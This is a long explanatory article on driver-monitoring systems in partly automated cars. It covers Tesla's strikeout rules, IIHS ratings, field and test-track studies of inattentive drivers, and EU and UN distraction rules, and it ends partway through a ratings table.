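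Euro NCAP requires the warning for sleep to differ from the one for distraction and to feel more urgent. If the driver is only drowsy, it lets the car suggest a rest area on the navigation screen instead of sounding an ordinary warning. A vibrating seat may rouse a tired driver for a while, but it doesn't make the driver less tired.

A recent crash may show how these systems cope with a sleeping driver. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, engaged. FSD is Tesla's partial automation for city streets and motorways. If his account is right, the car neither woke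 him nor stopped before it reached the cones and flares. But investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. It also matters how long he had been asleep, because even Euro NCAP's timing allows a car to travel for 11 seconds after the driver's eyes close before it has to begin an emergency stop. At 70 mph, that is about 340 metres.

### Checks that demand an answer

An attention check tells the driver to do something, as a warning does, and also makes them prove that they have done it. FSD normally relies on a cabin camera, but if the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically asks the driver to turn the wheel slightly. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, a driver who repeatedly ignores these requests gets escalating warnings and then can't use FSD for the rest of the drive.

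A driver's response to a warning shows that they are conscious and can move their arms, but not that they have looked at the traffic, and it soon goes out of date as evidence of their state. In a ten-minute recording that ended five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice left its hands-free mode and told the driver to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected his hands within two seconds. A few minutes later, he failed to see a stationary car on a straight, lit road.

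Railways have much longer experience with such checks. A train's vigilance device sounds an alarm or shows a light at intervals, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal. This works well when a driver has collapsed, but pressing the button becomes a habit, and a driver can keep doing it promptly while too drowsy to notice a red signal. Railway engineers have tried to make the habit harder to form by varying the interval between checks. They have also let ordinary use of the train's controls count as a response, so that the device doesn't interrupt a busy driver.

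Nudging a steering wheel every so often is at least as easy to learn as pressing a pedal, and a driver can also use an object to do it. The IIHS tests whether this defeats the monitoring by strapping up to five pounds of ankle weights to the rim of the wheel. Tesla warns that anyone who uses a device to defeat its monitoring may permanently lose the automation feature.

A check is more informative if the driver has to look at the road to answer it, and some checks can be part of the driving. The IIHS wants the driver to deliberately start or confirm every automatic lane change, and it accepts a look over the shoulder as well as a button press. The look is the better check because a careful driver would do it anyway. When a car has stopped in a queue, the IIHS wants it to move off by itself only if the driver is looking ahead or the stop has lasted less than ten seconds. After two minutes,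 it wants a deliberate action from the driver in any case. FSD changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, which makes it smoother to use but removes a natural opportunity to involve the driver.

Tesla also requires customers to watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can use FSD. They retake the quiz if they get a question wrong. The quiz can correct a false belief about what the car can do, but it can't do much to keep a driver attentive two hours into a journey, for the same reason that Mackworth's briefing didn't help the people watching his clock.

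### Stopping a car in traffic

If the driver doesn't respond to any warning, the system has to operate as if nobody is driving. The car can't keep going indefinitely, because it will eventually encounter a situation that needs a human, but stopping is also dangerous.

A partly automated car that stops in its lane at night becomes the same kind of hazard that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Slowing to 10 km/h (about 6 mph) instead of stopping hardly helps, because a car arriving at 70 mph still closes on it at about 64 mph. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which Teslas stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. Whatever made them stop, these cases show the danger of being stationary on a fast road. Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping in a motorway lane as a last resort,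 and their controller is designed partly to wake the driver early enough to avoid it.

A car can make the stop safer by braking gently, which gives the traffic behind time to react. At 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop from 70 mph. Hazard lights also help, and Tesla's cars turn them on while sounding a continuous chime and slowing to a halt. Euro NCAP's definition of an emergency function allows the car to stop in its own lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area. The hard shoulder is usually much safer than a live lane, but to reach it the car may have to cross other lanes with nobody checking its decisions. The IIHS also wants the car to call for help, either from the emergency services or through the manufacturer's own service, which could get an ambulance to a driver who has had a stroke.

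Most of these stops will involve drivers who are asleep, ill or intoxicated, since few others would sit through half a minute of alarms. If the car didn't stop, it would continue at full speed without a supervisor and eventually hit another vehicle. A gentle stop with the lights flashing is usually less dangerous, because although the stationary car is still a hazard, other drivers may avoid it.

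### Why the automation should not simply switch off

Turning the automation off as soon as the driver ignored a warning would be a serious mistake, even though it would be simpler. The car would stop steering just when the evidence was strongest that nobody was ready to take over.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.7 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If its steering straightened at 70 mph on a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, the car would cross the lane line in under a second and a half. The alert drivers in the simulator study that Lu and colleagues summarise took about that long just to get their hands on the wheel. Someone waking up or looking for a dropped phone would probably take longer.

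The IIHS therefore requires a car that is going to lock the driver out of the automation to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and to apply the lockout only then. In its test, the car fails to complete the sequence if lane centring drops out at any point during the 35 seconds.

The car can delay a penalty until a safe moment, but it may not be able to delay a handover when the automation fails. FSD sometimes detects that it can't steer the car, and then it sounds a chime and alerts the driver to take over immediately. This is another reason to bring the driver's attention back early.

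The same reasoning suggests that an inattentive driver sometimes needs more automation. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that switch on cruise control and lane centring if the driver falls asleep while steering by hand. Its emergency function for unresponsive drivers also begins with the car holding its lane and its distance from the traffic. In September 2026, Tesla began to introduce a feature with a similar purpose. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) explains that FSD can now switch itself on during manual driving if a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it. It can also do so if the driver seems inattentive, for instance when reaching into the back seat, or appears to have turned FSD off by accident. The accelerator then stops working, and light braking doesn't cancel the manoeuvre. The driver has to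 turn the wheel firmly to take back control.

One owner posted a video in which the feature apparently saved his car from hitting a kerb, but a single clip from a satisfied customer is weak evidence. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) points out that the feature's value depends on how often it acts when it shouldn't, and that Tesla had published no figure for this. A mistaken swerve is more serious than a mistaken chime, which only annoys the driver, because it could put the car into the next lane.

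### Lockouts and strikes

A lockout is a penalty the car imposes without the police or a court. In *A Tesla Model Y put me in the self-driving penalty box*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) describes getting one in his third hour of testing FSD in San Francisco. The car beeped loudly and persistently and told him he would have to steer for the rest of the drive. He found the monitoring annoying but thought it might be necessary for testing such software safely.

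Carmakers differ in whether they use lockouts. The IIHS looks for three things in an emergency procedure: an automatic slowdown, a call for help, and a lockout that lasts until the driver turns the car off and on again. When the IIHS rated 14 systems on cars from model years 2021 to 2024, only General Motors' Super Cruise provided all three. Tesla's two systems each provided two. Ford's BlueCruise provided only one, presumably the slowdown that the NTSB describes. A Ford driver who had ignored every warning could therefore have taken over and then turned the automation back on.

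Even Super Cruise's lockout, at least as the IIHS defines it, applies to few drivers. It takes effect only after the car has begun its emergency slowdown, and a driver who looks up at every chime and then goes back to their phone will never trigger that slowdown. The San Antonio driver looked up after both of his alerts, so such a lockout would have left his automation on. A manufacturer could catch these drivers by counting how many warnings they need, instead of waiting for one they ignore. It would have to set the limit high enough to allow for false alarms.

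The IIHS lockout is also easy to clear, because the driver can pull over and restart the car. Having to do so may be enough of a nuisance to deter a driver who wants to finish a text message. But because restarting clears the lockout, a driver who is locked out on every commute never faces a harsher penalty.

Tesla also penalises repeated inattention. If the driver receives several audible and visual warnings for inattention and the system disengages, it stays off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, the car suspends both FSD and Autosteer, its simpler lane-centring feature, for a week. The touchscreen shows how many strikeouts the driver has left. Taking over voluntarily doesn't count as one, which matters because a driver who feared a penalty might hesitate to intervene. During the suspension, the driver has to steer, but adaptive cruise control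 and active safety features, including emergency braking, stay on.

Tesla has made its penalties milder over time. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla has reduced the FSD suspension to one week*, suspended drivers originally had to wait until Tesla cleared everybody's strikes at once, which it did only every three to nine months. Tesla later cut the suspension to about two weeks and then to about one. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reports that a software update also halved the time a driver must go without a new strike to have one removed, from seven days to 3.5. Cars without a cabin camera, which have less evidence of what the driver is doing, allow three strikes instead of five.

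The forgiveness period matters more than the number of strikeouts allowed. Suppose a driver gets a strikeout every four days. Tesla forgives each one before the next, so the driver never has more than one on record and is never suspended, despite being locked out about 90 times a year. Under the old seven-day period, the same driver would have reached five strikeouts in 16 days. Tesla therefore now suspends drivers whose strikeouts come close together, but a driver who is regularly inattentive can lose nothing more than the automation for the rest of each trip.

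Milder rules may still have advantages. A suspension of several months penalizes people who made a few mistakes long ago and have since improved, and it gives them a strong reason to buy a device that fools the monitor. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* also states that the monitoring may issue alerts to attentive drivers and miss inattentive ones. Requiring several warnings before a strikeout gives attentive drivers some protection, but only to a limited extent, because errors tend to repeat. A camera that misreads a driver's eyes because of their shape or the driver's glasses may misread them at the second and third warnings too. Such a driver can avoid the strikeout by taking over, but then gets little use out of the feature.

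Tesla also counts strikeouts by car, not by driver, so one member of a family can lose the automation for everybody else. This may lead families to put pressure on the worst offender, but it weakens the link between the offence and the penalty, and someone who borrows a car may not care whether its automation works the following week.

Lockouts, like other penalties, do little to prevent unintentional lapses, and they can make matters worse. If a driver nods off, locking the system afterwards forces a tired person to steer by hand for the rest of the journey, without the lane centring that might have kept the car on the road. Requiring the driver to rest would be better. Because turning the automation off voluntarily carries no strike, lockouts may also lead drivers who want to read a message to switch to manual driving first, leaving the car unsteered while they read.

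## Whether monitored drivers stay ready to act

A driver who answers every warning promptly may still be a poor supervisor. To avoid a crash, the driver has to look at the road, notice the hazard, and then brake or steer in time. A driver can fail at any of these steps while managing the others. The San Antonio driver looked at the road between glances at the screen and still did not notice the stopped Honda, and a driver who does notice a stopped car may leave the braking to the automation. Most studies of drivers measure only where they look or what their hands are doing, because cameras record this easily and crashes are too rare to measure in a study of a few dozen people.

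### A month in a partly automated Volvo

The most realistic evidence comes from two studies in which the IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars fitted with cameras for about a month. The first, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 drivers recruited around Boston in 2017 Volvo S90s. Volvo's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel and checked for them by steering torque. The drivers could use it as much as they liked. Analysts then reviewed 139 hours of motorway video and noted when each driver was handling a phone, eating, grooming or pressing buttons.

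Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the lane centring working in more places. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent on these distracting activities.

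| | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Group B | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Group C | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with the automation on than when driving by hand, perhaps because they were still wary of it. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with it on, as would be expected from automation complacency. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

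Only in the second two weeks did groups A and B do distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, weighted by hours driven, both groups were distracted for about 11 percent of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14 and 12 percent respectively when driving by hand. The IIHS's own summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), therefore overstates the result when it says that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist.

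The trend in these two groups also rests on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total. They were distracted for a quarter of that time, about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, drinking or grooming, so one or two drivers eating could explain much of the increase. The increase is statistically significant, but the researchers' estimate of its size ranges from a 1.2-fold to a nearly 16-fold rise in the odds of distraction.

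Group C is better evidence, with 26 hours of automated driving. Its drivers received more urgent warnings than the others and were still the most distracted. But they drove more on motorways, and their training had stressed the benefits of the automation, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The study can't separate these influences from the effect of the software.

The third of the time that drivers spent distracted was also not all spent looking away from the road. The figure includes holding a phone, which group C did for 9 percent of all its driving, and pressing buttons on the steering wheel, some of which control the automation. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers actively manipulated a phone less than 1 percent of the time. Someone holding a phone may be watching the road, although they are less ready to steer.

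### Learning the timing of the reminders

The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people as they got to know the warnings. None had used partial automation before, and each was lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention by steering torque and did not yet use the cabin camera. It first gave a silent reminder, with a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, usually within 15 seconds, the car sounded a tone and then two more. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

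The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. They responded before the first tone in 98 percent of cases.

| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, escalations had fallen by 64 percent, and drivers were answering the first reminder almost half a second faster than in the first week. Those two figures alone would make the system look successful, but other measures had got worse. First reminders had risen by 26 percent. In the seconds before, during and after those reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and they were also looking away from the road more and doing more unrelated things.

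Mueller and colleagues think the drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car's warnings became a nuisance. They think the drivers did something else until the light flashed, nudged the wheel, and carried on. This would explain why the researchers found more first reminders and fewer escalations. Some drivers of partly automated cars defeat the checks altogether.

The reminders may have encouraged the habit. In about half of the cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder appeared but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some of the 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) complained that the automation had switched itself off while they were supervising it. A driver who gets a reminder while watching the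 road learns that the car requires a nudge of the wheel that has little to do with the traffic.

The fall in lockouts from nine to one may not mean that drivers learned from the penalty, because only four drivers were ever locked out and one of them accounts for 12 of the 16 cases. After being locked out, three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds on at least one occasion. The other ten drivers were never locked out.

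It is hard to say whether the drivers became safer. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, and the reminders may have replaced some long ones with short ones. But as the IIHS's summary acknowledges, short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. A driver who looks up for only two seconds has much less time than people need to work out where the surrounding cars are. The researchers analysed the video only around alerts, so they can't say how much of the whole journey the drivers spent distracted. Darkness and sunglasses also left them without usable gaze data for about a third of the first reminders and for 11 of the 16 lockouts.

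### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Neither field study could test what the drivers would have done in an emergency, since researchers can't put a stationary car in front of people on a public motorway. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by engineers and researchers at Volvo Cars, reports three experiments that did this on a test track with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses the 76 drivers from the second and third experiments in more detail.

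Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and that they would need to intervene in some situations, such as when an object was in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants had received these instructions in detailed classroom training. Participants who looked away for too long or too often got a message to watch the road, followed by a sound if they ignored it.

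Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead, three seconds away. Drivers could have seen the object from a crest eight seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. This is similar to the motorway example, but at a lower speed.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object, even though the reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. All but one of the 76 watched the road throughout the last two seconds.

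Holding the wheel didn't help either. The researchers required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on it and let the other 46 choose.

| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands optional | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Thirty percent of the drivers with the hands-on rule crashed, compared with 26 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that drivers under the rule didn't start to steer significantly earlier. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel.

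### Waiting for the car to act

In a follow-up that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to deal with the object, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. After the event, all participants also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. The 46 who reported high trust had all 21 crashes, and the 26 who reported low trust had none.

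These ratings may be somewhat unreliable, because a person who has just hit something without braking may say they trusted the car to explain why. Trust also can't fully explain the collisions, since 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the object.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how a driver could watch an obstacle all the way to the impact. People driving by hand treat the growing image of a stationary object as a cue to brake, because nobody else will do it. But if a car has been controlling its speed smoothly for half an hour, its driver expects the image to grow somewhat before the automation reacts, so growth isn't yet a sign that anything is wrong. By the time the image has grown more than expected, there may be too little time left to steer. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but others could test it by warning drivers just before the obstacle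 appears. If the explanation is right, those drivers should respond earlier, because they would start judging the obstacle's approach for themselves.

The result is a problem for any system that measures gaze. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in line with it. On the test track, a perfect camera would have correctly reported that the drivers were looking at the road, and 21 of them would still have crashed. More accurate eye tracking can't fix this, because those drivers did not understand that they had to act. An explanation beforehand did not reliably give them that understanding.

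Another follow-up, however, examined a longer period, the half hour before the obstacle, and found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the road ahead, and responding slowly to reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70 percent had looked at the road too little. Software that tracked drivers over the whole journey might therefore identify some risky ones before they met a hazard. Slow responses may be a less useful sign in cars that people own, because the Tesla drivers answered reminders faster over time while paying less attention.

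The experiment took place without other traffic and with a researcher in the car, and all the drivers knew they were in a study, so some may have assumed that nothing really dangerous could happen. They may also have cared little about hitting a rubbish bag, although drivers hit the inflatable car about as often. Because all 76 were supervising automation, the experiment can't show how many would have crashed when driving by hand. The reanalysis used the same people, so it isn't a replication.

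The finding about hands may also not apply to every kind of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers coped better if the system had made them hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders. This makes sense, because drivers holding the wheel can feel and resist a steering error, but they can't feel through it that the car is not going to brake.

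### Looking in time but acting late

A newer experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), separates looking from acting more directly. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 drivers each drove through a town at 30 mph four times, by day and after dark, by hand and with hands-off partial automation. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. Half of these events turned into real hazards.

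Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers looked at the real hazards about as early with the automation as without it, but they braked or steered later with it. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the hazard developed, so a negative number means that drivers acted before that moment.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Partial automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | −0.58 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
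| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 | −0.59 | 1.05 |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in one second, which can determine whether it stops before hitting a pedestrian. The comparison may favour manual driving a little, because any steering movement of more than two degrees counted as a reaction and people driving by hand are steering anyway. But drivers using the automation also had less time left before a collision when they reacted. Lighting did not significantly affect how soon they reacted.

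Unlike Victor's participants, these drivers had been told that the automation could not detect any hazards, so they had little reason to wait for it to brake, but they still reacted late. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to move hands and feet back to the controls. Acting early also had a drawback, because touching the brake switched the automation off and the driver then had to turn it back on. A person driving by hand loses almost nothing by easing off for a pedestrian who might step out. When the pedestrian stopped at the kerb, participants eased off less often with the automation on. Ignoring a pedestrian who stays on the pavement does no harm, but drivers can't know in advance which ones will.

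A first look doesn't prove that the driver has recognised a hazard. To assess recognition, Lee and colleagues cite simulator work by Greenlee's group in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Over 40 minutes, overall performance did not differ significantly between partial automation and manual driving. But it declined more steeply with the automation, as drivers raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones (a fall in d′, in signal detection theory). The Leeds drives lasted only nine minutes and contained a hazard or near-hazard every minute, so they show drivers close to their best.

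Other experiments measure only where drivers look. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulated car with conditional automation. Participants watched the road when driving by hand, but when the car was driving they looked for long periods at a tablet on the dashboard, although the researchers had given them no other task. The tablet showed the speed limit and upcoming roadworks, so looking at it was useful, and conditional automation allows drivers to do so. Still, drivers seem to look at a screen when they have little else to do. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 study of warnings in hands-on cars, summarises earlier experiments in which drivers using hands-off partial automation spread their gaze more widely and looked less often at the places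 that matter most for safety.

Not all the evidence shows a decline. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people on a test track in Stuttgart. On 17-minute rides, participants supervising partial automation were no sleepier than when they drove by hand, and their mental workload was about the same. They became sleepier only in the conditional automation ride, when they believed the car would ask for help if it needed any. Being told to supervise may therefore keep people awake for a while, but such short rides provide little evidence about the second hour of a motorway journey.

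### Sharing the steering

If drivers hesitate to intervene because doing so switches the automation off, carmakers could keep it on when they intervene. Cooperative steering, used in Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, lets the driver move the car within its lane and feel the system continue to help. In the versions the IIHS examined, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centring the car when the driver steered. Super Cruise could resume by itself once the driver had re-centred the car and stopped steering, but the driver had to turn Autopilot back on.

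*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 regular users of these four systems. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's seat with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In the others, the car overtook a pickup truck towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, and in the more alarming version the truck had been weaving. Participants then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

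On the clear road, both groups gave similar answers about whether they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the truck was driving steadily, owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 26 percent more likely to say they would steer away from the truck. When the truck had been weaving, they were 48 percent less likely and 29 percent more likely, respectively. These differences are relative. For example, if 20 percent of the other owners said they would keep their hands off, a 40 percent reduction would mean 12 percent of cooperative-system owners said so.

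Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference is unlikely to explain the result. But people choose their cars, and Ford and Nissan owners may have been more cautious to begin with. Most participants also believed that their system was cooperative, whether or not it was. Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, suggests that design can shape drivers' habits without their realising it, because owners of the other systems have learned that if they steer, they will have the trouble of turning the automation back on.

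The survey measured what people said they would do while watching a video of a hazard they had already noticed, so it can't show whether cooperative steering helps drivers notice hazards or avoid crashes. The test-track results give reason to doubt that keeping hands on the wheel would be enough. A willingness to steer early is more promising, since the drivers who crashed on the track mostly steered late or not at all. Victor and colleagues recommended that automation that relies on the driver should make it unmistakable that the driver leads and shares control. None of these studies tested whether a cooperative system would have reduced the 28 percent crash rate.

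### Counting videos of sleeping drivers

All of these participants had volunteered for research, and most knew that somebody was watching. Outside such studies, NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, cited the videos in a September 2026 letter asking the US government to act. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that people had posted 17 of them that year, after Tesla's 2023 recall to improve its attention monitoring.

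If even a few of the videos really show sleeping drivers, a Tesla can carry a sleeping driver through traffic despite the monitoring, at least for the length of the clip. A long clip is much stronger evidence than a short one. A ten-second clip doesn't show that anything has malfunctioned, because Euro NCAP's timing allows 11 seconds before an emergency stop.

Some of the drivers may not have been asleep. InsideEVs describes a viral clip of a woman who seemed to be sleeping but later told commenters that her eyes were open. Teslarati reports that another motorist followed a Tesla for more than 15 minutes on a Californian motorway, trying to wake its driver. The highway patrol found her awake when it caught up, though she may have been asleep earlier. Carscoops says it was unclear whether the car in another video was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot, so a clip may not show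 which system failed to respond.

The count of videos doesn't measure how common sleeping is. One of the US regulator's investigations covers 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, and nobody knows how many of their journeys a passer-by could have filmed. Most sleeping drivers probably go unrecorded, especially at night, while a striking clip may lead other drivers to pretend to sleep. The 17 videos from 2026 don't establish a trend either, because the number would also rise if more cars had the software, more people wanted to film them or the search was more thorough.

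The videos also can't show whether automation makes falling asleep more or less dangerous. A person who falls asleep while driving by hand usually leaves the lane within seconds, before anyone can film it, whereas a partly automated car may continue for miles. Automation may prevent crashes among people who would have fallen asleep anyway, encourage people to drive when they are too tired, or both. To find out, researchers would need recordings of drivers' eyelids from a representative sample of journeys, with and without automation, along with the distance driven and the number of crashes.

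## Rules that make manufacturers enforce attention

Carmakers have a commercial reason to be lenient with inattentive drivers. People pay for partial automation because it makes driving less tiring, and a company whose cars warn them sooner than a rival's may lose their business. Governments and testing organisations counter this incentive by requiring monitoring equipment in new cars, publishing ratings that buyers can compare, and recalling cars that do too little to keep drivers attentive. Europe relies mainly on requirements and ratings, and the United States on ratings and recalls.

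### Distraction warnings in every new European car

Since 2024, the EU has required new car models to warn distracted drivers, and in July 2026 it extended the rule to all new cars, according to the NTSB. The rule applies to cars with or without automation.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds for conditions that make the driver's eyes harder to track, if they have declared those conditions in their documents. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it can intensify until the driver looks up.

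The rule applies only when the driver looks down, roughly more than 30 degrees below eye level. It excludes the windows, a ten-degree margin around them, and anything far off to the side. A driver reading a phone in their lap will therefore get a warning, but the rule doesn't require one for a driver who holds the phone up against the windscreen, as the volunteer did in the NTSB's Philadelphia test.

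The rule also does little about repeated short looks. Manufacturers choose how long a look at the road must last to reset the timer, and the minimum is 50 milliseconds, about as long as the eye takes to jump from one point to another. With that setting, every look at the road in the San Antonio crash would have reset the timer, as it did in the Ford. With a threshold of half a second, none would have. The driver's looks at the screen, counted from the start of the recording, would then have added up to 3.5 seconds about 0.7 seconds before the impact, which is still too late.

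Even the basic limit lets drivers look away for longer than researchers consider safe. A 2006 study of everyday driving found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels. But a two-second limit would set off many more alarms, and the EU rule lets drivers switch the warnings off until they next start the car. A stricter rule might protect fewer people if it led more drivers to turn the warnings off.

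The rule doesn't require hands on the wheel, an automatic slowdown or a lockout. It also forbids the system to identify the driver, so a carmaker couldn't use it to count each family member's lapses separately. When partial automation is on, the manufacturer may suspend the distraction warning if the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own, so the rule matters most for people driving by hand.

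Approval is not very demanding either. The authorities' spot checks require only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. Euro NCAP's laboratories have theirs wear a randomly chosen hat, mask or pair of dark glasses.

Still, a legal requirement applies to cheap cars and reluctant manufacturers, which a voluntary rating may not. It is too early to know how many crashes the EU's requirement prevents, because it has covered all new cars for only five months and most cars on European roads are older. Other countries can now adopt the same approach. In March 2026, the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted a distraction-warning regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks such rules.

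### Hands-free driving under UN rules

*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers partial automation systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". If the driver has let go of the wheel, a car approved under the regulation issues a "hands-on request", an instruction to take hold again.

UN negotiators have been working on rules that would let drivers take their hands off the wheel if the car monitors them more closely. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed new standards that allow hands-off driving on motorways. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC objects mainly to another change, which lets the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The car could do this on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and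 on other roads, including city streets, while they are on it.

In return, manufacturers would have to provide better monitoring of disengaged drivers, stronger warning strategies, physical tests, and monitoring of cars already in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). The draft went to the World Forum for review in April 2026. A separate proposal from the same month would also let cars skip requests to put hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

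According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's delegate welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but thought that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts by itself might bring these systems too close to automated driving. When the car both steers and decides when to overtake, the driver only has to watch, which is the part of driving people do worst.

The evidence on dropping the hands-on rule is less worrying. In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those who didn't, so dropping the rule may do little harm when a car fails to brake, though it may do more when the car fails to steer. Dropping confirmation seems harder to justify, since it is one of the few checks that are part of the driving. The same feature could satisfy the new UN standards and lose a car points with the IIHS.

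In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require cars with partial automation to detect both when the driver's hands are off the wheel and when their eyes are off the road. The draft proposed a start date of 2027.

### What the ratings reward

American buyers have had safety ratings for partial automation since 12 March 2024, when the IIHS published its first results. According to the IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), one of the 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal, 11 were poor, and none earned the top rating of good. The table shows six of the systems.

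| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
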